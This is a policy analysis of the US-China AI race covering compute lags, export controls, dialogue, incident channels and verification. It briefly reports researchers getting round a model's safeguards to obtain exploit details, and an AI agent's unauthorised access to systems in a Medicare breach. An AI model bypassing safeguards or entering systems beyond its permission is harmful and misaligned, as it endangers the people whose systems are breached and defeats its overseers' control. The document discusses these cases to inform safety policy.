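Followers also catch up because training becomes cheaper. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln *g* years. That is 2.1 years at 3x, 1.3 years at 6x and 0.8 years at 16x. Scher and colleagues assumed a rate of about 3x. After R1 came out, Amodei told ChinaTalk that costs were falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 1.7 years.

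The same gains also help the leader, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They distinguish an access effect, where more developers can reach a given capability, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more capability from the compute it already has.

Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower trains with 10²⁵, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After 2.1 years, the follower can build what the leader has today with its 10²⁵ FLOP (the access effect). By then, the leader's 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would take 10²⁷ today (the performance effect), so the leader still has a tenfold advantage. The leader usually encounters a new danger first, which gives governments some warning before many others encounter it.

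The performance effect matters less where capability has a ceiling. Once a model can find nearly every flaw in a piece of software, a better model can find few more, so a follower can catch up.

Followers also add chips. If both sides' compute grows by a factor *h* each year, a follower with 1/*r* of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present capability after ln *r* / ln(*gh*) years, assuming that better methods reach both sides at the same time. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. If *h* is 3.3 and *g* is 3, keeping new methods secret for six months lengthens the lag by about three months rather than six, because the follower makes up the rest by adding chips.

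### Export controls since 2022

Export controls are meant to raise *r*, the leader's advantage in compute. The American government has revised them several times, often to close a gap in the previous version.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Limits on advanced chips, based on computing power and the speed of connections between chips, and on chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections |
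| **October 2023** | A limit based on performance density, and licence requirements for 43 countries | Nvidia sold China the H20, which is better for running models than for training them, and Chinese firms rented chips abroad |
| **January 2025** | The AI Diffusion Rule, with caps on computing power for dozens of countries | The government never enforced the rule |
| **December 2025** | President Trump allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Chinese companies ordered few |
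| **November 2026** | Licences for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence |

Smugglers also got around the export controls. Citing unconfirmed figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, including about 10,000 H100s that he thought smugglers or shell companies must have obtained. He never expected the controls to stop purchases of that size, but he thought they could stop a company from getting a million chips, because a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide.

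Renting chips was a larger gap because many people thought it was legal. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. According to a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed much of it served ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

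The November 2026 rule deals with this by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train V3, so 750 similar chips would need about five months to repeat the training. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a modest model without its supplier needing a licence, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

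The rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by paying someone else to do the training. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence in any case, unless they go to American companies that report on their chips.

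Officials claim that the 2023 rule already banned such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this claim will surprise many companies in the region. Enforcement will depend on data centres finding out who owns their customers. Because the transition lasts until February 2027, nobody can yet say how much compute China will lose.

### Chinese chips and the compute each side has

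Chinese companies could buy more American chips than they do. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. The small number of orders is weak evidence that Chinese developers have enough compute, because Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips and their executives complain of a compute shortage.

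Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking machines. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Amodei expected China to need 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips.

Estimates of the present gap vary. Chhabra testified in 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that their makers produced perhaps 100 times as many, which together would imply 400 times as much computing power. But Anthropic's *2028* later cited an analysis in which Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's, which implies a ratio of only 25. Other American chipmakers can explain only a small part of the difference, because Nvidia makes most American chips. Chhabra's figure for quantity was probably too high.

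The formula above turns three estimates of the compute ratio into a predicted lag, if both sides' compute grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Estimate | Ratio *r* | Lag at *g* = 3 | Lag at *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American and Chinese shares of the 500 largest AI supercomputers** | 5 | 8 months | 6 months |
| **American and Chinese compute if controls tighten** | 11 | 13 months | 10 months |
| **Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026** | 25 | 17 months | 13 months |

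The first row comes closest to the lags that testers have measured. It covers existing compute, including American chips in China. The last row shows what might happen if China had to rely on Huawei. The calculation assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest training runs, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that the 12-month lead Anthropic hopes for is arithmetically possible if the controls work well, and that a 24-month lead would need more than an advantage in chips.

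The record since 2022 supports only a modest claim for the controls' effect. A shortage of chips is the most obvious reason China has not fully caught up, but its lag fell from more than a year to about half a year while the controls were in force. Chhabra replies that the right comparison is with a world without controls, in which China might have caught up. That is plausible, but nobody can test it.

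### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government also applied export controls to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the company shut off both for every customer.

Export rules did cause the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable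 way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The reason for the order is less certain, because Anthropic says the letter did not give details. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) mentions reports that the White House was worried about Chinese access.

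If China was the concern, the order may have withheld very little. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It shows that Washington can cut off access to a model worldwide in an afternoon, but that an order this broad also cuts off its allies and its own citizens.

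### Capital, secrecy and complexity

Revenue reinforces a lead in compute because it lets a company buy more chips and pay its researchers more. The advantage lasts only while customers pay extra for the best model. Cheap models that are a few months old can take some of that revenue, especially for simple work.

A company can also protect its lead by keeping its best models private. Followers then can't distil them, and may not know what is possible. But a private model earns less, which leaves the leader less money to stay ahead. Project Glasswing was a compromise, a restricted release that was neither fully private nor public. Interconnected argues that restricted releases are unlikely to change much, because many Chinese developers don't depend on distillation.

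The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a different reason why a lead might last. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons have become so complex that designs and stolen data are no longer enough to copy them. Much of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams of engineers who have solved thousands of small problems together. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Germany launched a comparable ship two years later. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli consider it inferior despite extensive Chinese spying.

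Their argument applies well to chipmaking machines, and fairly well to the companies that build frontier models. It does not apply to a finished model, because a copy of the model's weights works as well as the original, whereas a stolen jet design still needs a factory. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier rather than 12 years behind it, so language models are evidently easier to imitate than stealth fighters.

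### AI research feedback

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is AI research feedback. A simple model shows when it would widen a gap. Let *L* and *F* be the capability of the leader and the follower, and *L′* and *F′* their growth per year:

*L′ = fL*

*F′ = cfF + d(L − F)*

Here *f* is the strength of the feedback. At the same capability, the follower does research at a fraction *c* of the leader's speed, perhaps because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Diffusion by all routes closes the gap at rate *d*.

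If *c* is 1, the gap *L − F* grows at the rate *f − d*, so it widens only when feedback is stronger than diffusion. In the table, the leader starts at 100 and doubles every year (*f* = 0.69), while the follower starts at 71, six months behind.

| Follower's speed and diffusion | Gap after a year (29 now) | Lag after a year (6 months now) | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same speed, none** | 59 | 6 months | 6 months |
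| **Same speed, slow (*d* = 0.3)** | 43 | 4 months | Shrinks towards zero |
| **Half speed, fast (*d* = 1)** | 53 | 5 months | 5 months |
| **Half speed, slow (*d* = 0.3)** | 82 | 9 months | 13 months |
| **Half speed, none** | 100 | 12 months | Grows by 6 months a year |

In the second row, the gap in capability grows by half while the lag in months shrinks, so whether the follower is catching up depends on which measure is used. Feedback by itself never lengthens the lag. The lag grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same level of capability, and even then it stops growing as long as some diffusion continues. The numbers are invented, but they show why chip controls and secrecy would matter more if AI did most of the research.

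Companies report that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so these figures need outside confirmation. It had also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, but writing code is only part of research.

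A 26% share does not imply a large increase in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The calculation leaves out the help people get from Claude on work they still lead, and it treats the 26% as a share of time, which it may not be.

Cunningham and colleagues likewise found in September 2026 that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring the next improvement at least as quickly, without more people or chips. This finding is compatible with Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development, because AI can do that before the loop is self-sustaining. But if Claude's share really rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, their finding could soon be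 out of date.

### From months to lasting dominance

A lead of months could become permanent only if something like the last row of the table happened. The leader would have to do research much faster than its rival and let almost nothing leak through published papers, open weights, distillation, spies or staff. Even then, its lead would take three years to grow from six months to two years. During that time, the leader would be selling few of its best models, and the rival would have strong reasons to steal them or attack the data centres.

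The leader would also have to turn better software into power over other states. It could do this fairly quickly with cyberattacks, where a model can act directly. Building weapons and factories takes longer, and China has advantages there. Chhabra puts China's manufacturing and defence industry at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times. A lead in AI would make China's nuclear weapons useless only if the leader could find and disable nearly all of them.

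Amodei would reply that a lead need not last decades to be decisive. He told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030, so it would hardly matter if China caught up in chips after 10 to 15 years. He would be right if research feedback became strong enough to compress many years of progress into a few months. The leader could then do something irreversible before its rival caught up, such as disabling the rival's AI projects.

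Nothing measured so far shows a lead growing in that way. If feedback were strong enough to make a lead permanent, the first sign should be China's lag lengthening from one generation of models to the next, but that lag has shown no clear trend since early 2025. However, if the leading companies kept their best models private, outsiders might not see the lag lengthen until the leader used its advantage.

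## Whether the United States and China would agree

Two governments will sign and keep an agreement only if each expects to do better under it than by racing. That depends partly on how dangerous each thinks the race is, and partly on whether each trusts the other to hold back. Talks between the United States and China give some evidence on both.

### The same race as two different games

Suppose each country either races or restrains itself. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Now add a chance *p* that any racing ends in a catastrophe, which lowers each country's payoff by 10.

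If both governments put *p* at 5%, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 4.5 |
| **United States races** | 4.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.5, although both would prefer 3. If they estimate *p* at 40%, the payoffs change.

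| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| **United States races** | 1, −4 | −2, −2 |

This second game is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In the story it is named after, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each country now prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but still prefers to race if the other races. The game changes at a risk of 20%, where racing alone is worth the same as joint restraint (5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3).

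Even in a stag hunt, a country should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. With these numbers, it must put that probability above 0.2/*p*, which is 80% if the risk *p* is 25% and 50% if it is 40%.

Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If China puts the risk at 40% and the United States puts it at 5%, the United States will race regardless. China will expect this and race too, because −2 is better than −4. (The example assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If it added more than 20 percentage points, a country should hold back even while the other raced.)

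Agreement is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because countries can punish cheating. Suppose the two countries play the first game every year, and each restrains itself until the other cheats, then races every year after that. A country that cheats gets 4.5 in the first year and 1.5 in each later year, compared with 3 a year if it keeps restraining itself. Restraint is then the better choice if there is more than a 50% chance each year that the game will continue. But each side has to be able to detect cheating, and one year of cheating must not be enough to decide the contest. It could be enough if advances in AI greatly speed up further AI research.

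Both governments have raced so far, which fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which neither trusts the other. Their leaders' statements are only a little more informative. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day he said it "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. Neither has put a probability on the danger, and a leader who wanted a rival to slow down would have reason to exaggerate it.

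### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. More caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. If it is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

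Suppose two teams each know how capable both are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that careful, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%, and if the lead also doubles, it falls to zero. The model therefore gives some support to both those who want a longer lead and those who want better relations.

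Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result is that teams are most careful when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The table applies the model to two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner's safety level (at most 1)** | 1/(2*e*) | *c*/(1 + *e*) | Δ/*e* |
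| **Average risk of disaster at *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Average risk of disaster at *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how far ahead or behind it is gains less from cutting corners on safety, because doing so may not change who wins. If it learns that the race is close, it has more reason to do so, because even a small cut in safety could decide the result.

For the United States and China, this is a weaker argument against letting rivals see each other's progress than it first appears, because each government can already find out roughly how capable its own developers are. The relevant change is therefore from the second column to the third. In these examples, learning about the rival as well leaves the risk unchanged when enmity is complete and reduces it when enmity is lower. The model also assumes a single winner-take-all race between teams that cannot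 negotiate, so it is more useful for understanding what makes cutting corners attractive than for estimating the danger.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and later at Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

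On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts, so the evidence doesn't rest on one side's claim. The statement did not provide for inspections or define control. It was easy to accept because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. In terms of the two games, each side preferred restraint even if the other did not reciprocate.

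### Beijing and Washington, 2026

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that nothing followed the Geneva talks until Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a new round. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. The United States therefore has a good reason to attend, but Chinese officials also have a reason to say little.

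The new round took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Attaching AI to the trade talks puts it in the hands of powerful negotiators who already meet regularly, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or chips can more easily interrupt the discussion of safety.

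Before he met Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump's description of China's position was at best incomplete.

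At the summit, the two countries nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

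The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Yet Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still calls the new forum the China-US artificial intelligence dialogue, and Chinese state media also used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's later remarks. The name itself matters little, but the difference is a reason to be careful when only one government reports an agreement.

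### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, three days after the American government announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reports. In the same interview he described the agreement more broadly, as covering any military decision that AI makes. The broader promise could cover a drone choosing its route, while the narrower one leaves almost everything short of a major operation to AI.

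No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA. In the Chinese readout, Xi instead says that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. The Chinese readout is compatible with Bessent's account, and China's silence on the agreement is not a denial. But Bessent's account is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

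| Meeting | What both governments have reported | What only one has reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue on AI and an incident channel | United States: both will say "super intelligence" |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | The leaders discussed human control of AI | United States: a rule on military operations, and future "joint guardrails" |

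A rule for all major operations would also be harder to keep than one for nuclear weapons. Leaders rarely have to consider a nuclear launch, but an army at war makes decisions constantly, and the faster side may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions must be made by people.

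As Centrum.cz points out, the American government has not explained whether one person could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If an AI proposed 500 targets in an hour and the rule required only one approval, a person could approve them all at the start. If the rule required confirmation of every strike, an officer would have about seven seconds per target, which is hardly enough time to assess it. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor the rule, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and detecting a violation from outside would be difficult.

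At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. But on 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or dates. When NBC asked him about guardrails on a "minimal basis", a phrase he had used, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

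The two positions can be consistent, since a bargain between two governments would not need a global regulator. The talk of guardrails is a change from September, when Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, but it is too vague to show that he would accept a limit on American companies.

### The November round and the Miami summit

Bessent said on 10 November that talks in Shenzhen would cover ways to test advanced models and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests is a sensible place for rivals to start because it would probably reveal less about their progress than sharing their models' results. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would cover misuse, VOA reports.

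It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place by the November deadline. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened or been called off. The Geneva talks of 2024 stalled after one round, so a second meeting would be modest but useful evidence that this dialogue is more durable.

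Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trade is the main unfinished business. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects them to address tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports and the future of the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves. Neither government has announced a text on joint AI guardrails for Miami.

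The chip dispute has not ended the talks so far. The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, so the American limits threatened a large part of China's supply. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits broke the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But it then extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other critical minerals, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing wants stable relations with Washington, but much weaker evidence that it would limit its own AI, which would be a bigger sacrifice than delaying retaliation.

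Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that the present relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In a race like that, neither side wants to make concessions. He still expects a dialogue to help each government understand the risks. If the dialogue raised their estimates of the danger, it could move them from the first game towards the second.

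### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and senior officials were contacting one another directly instead, VOA reported, citing Reuters' sources. Direct contact may be enough for a crisis that unfolds over days, but a group of AI agents can do a great deal of damage before officials reach one another.

The governments first have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare breach had happened to a Chinese portal, it would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold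 gives earlier warnings, but officials may stop paying attention if most are trivial.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can explain an accident by saying the agent came from one of its companies and nobody ordered an attack. It is unlikely to use the channel to confess to an attack of its own, but the two governments could use it to warn each other about criminals or terrorists. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

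A government also has to want to report. Suppose admitting an incident does it 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while an incident that the other side discovers and mistakes for an attack does it 20. Reporting is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is above 5% (0.05 × 20 = 1). The channel should therefore work best for incidents the other country is likely to notice. It will be less useful for a near miss inside a laboratory, even though that may better indicate what future models could do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

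Triolo expects that receiving and understanding the messages will require dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. For comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock.

American and Chinese officers already have similar arrangements for ships and aircraft. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and they held naval safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Both crews can see a near collision at sea, which gives these talks an advantage over talks on AI. After an AI incident, the country the agent came from may be the only one that knows what happened.

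The military channels have also failed in tense periods. China cancelled the naval safety talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful when tension rises, but this record suggests that either side might close it as a protest. A rule that technical staff keep talking whatever their leaders do would help if both governments followed it.

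### The duty to report at home

Triolo puts domestic reporting first and the threshold for sharing incidents between governments second, because a government cannot pass on an incident that its own companies have not reported. In the Medicare case, instant communication between the US and Australian governments would not have shortened the delay of nearly twelve weeks unless OpenAI had told the US government about the incident.

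Each country has only some of the necessary rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline is too slow for an emergency, and a report to the state does not by itself alert the federal government. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network. They might not clearly cover a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign network.

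The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, could form part of the American side of an agreement with China. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. CNA (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
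|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce how they will put internal controls in place, including controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

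The control on unexpected access targets the kind of failure that happened in the Medicare case. If it works, companies should notice a breach sooner. But none of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to report incidents to the government, and a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty. The government could add a reporting duty without creating a large regulator, though some office would still have to receive the reports.

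The accord might also give American negotiators something specific to discuss. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. By February, Bessent could show He the minimum standards of six American companies and ask which of them Chinese developers already meet. Each government could then apply similar standards at home without sharing its models or accepting foreign inspectors. Such standards would be easier to agree on than a limit on capability, because each country would gain from safer models even if the other broke its promise.

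## Whether compliance could be verified

A limit on what countries may build would need much closer checking than minimum safety standards would, because a country that cheated on the limit could pull ahead while its rival complied.

### What inspectors would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that companies and governments first declare their chips and what they use them for. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

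1. Did the declared work happen as declared?
2. Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
3. Are known data centres doing anything else?
4. Does anyone have large numbers of undeclared chips?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of three kinds of violation but only 20% of a fourth, the chance of catching a determined cheat is about 20%.

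The second question includes how capable a model is, which is harder to establish than how much compute was used to train it. Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit and still not know whether the model is dangerous, because present safety tests are unreliable. The November 2025 draft agreement adds a fifth question, whether researchers are secretly working on banned methods. Counting chips would not answer this question, because such research may need few of them.

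### Why large training runs are the easiest to see

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data. At a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. That is about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $87 million. The earlier table of the draft's limits assumed full speed, so its times are shorter.

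| Training compute | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 29,000 | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 29 million | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |

Satellites can find the larger sites without the host country's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts supplies about 10,000 H100s, which need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. Satellites would therefore probably detect the site of a 10²⁶ run, but might miss the site of a 10²⁵ run. This threshold comes from one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

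The choice of limit therefore affects how easy an agreement is to check. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and the November 2025 draft above 10²⁴. The lowest limit leaves the widest safety margin, but satellites would be little help in enforcing it.

### Chip declarations and inspections

Inspectors would start with an incomplete list of who owns the world's frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips could carry out about 345 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP simultaneously,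 so an agreement would depend heavily on the first round of declarations.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make the essential parts. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

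Much of the practical experience with verification comes from export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that the United States could use within about a year. They rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective but costly, and guided video tours as cheaper but less reliable.

Avellar and Grunewald also recommend a location check that export officials do not yet use. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check works only once a chip is running, so it would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using it continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

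Inspections can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that they staged an inspection to hide the scheme. Inspectors also need to know what should be at a site. American export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but usually not how many it has now.

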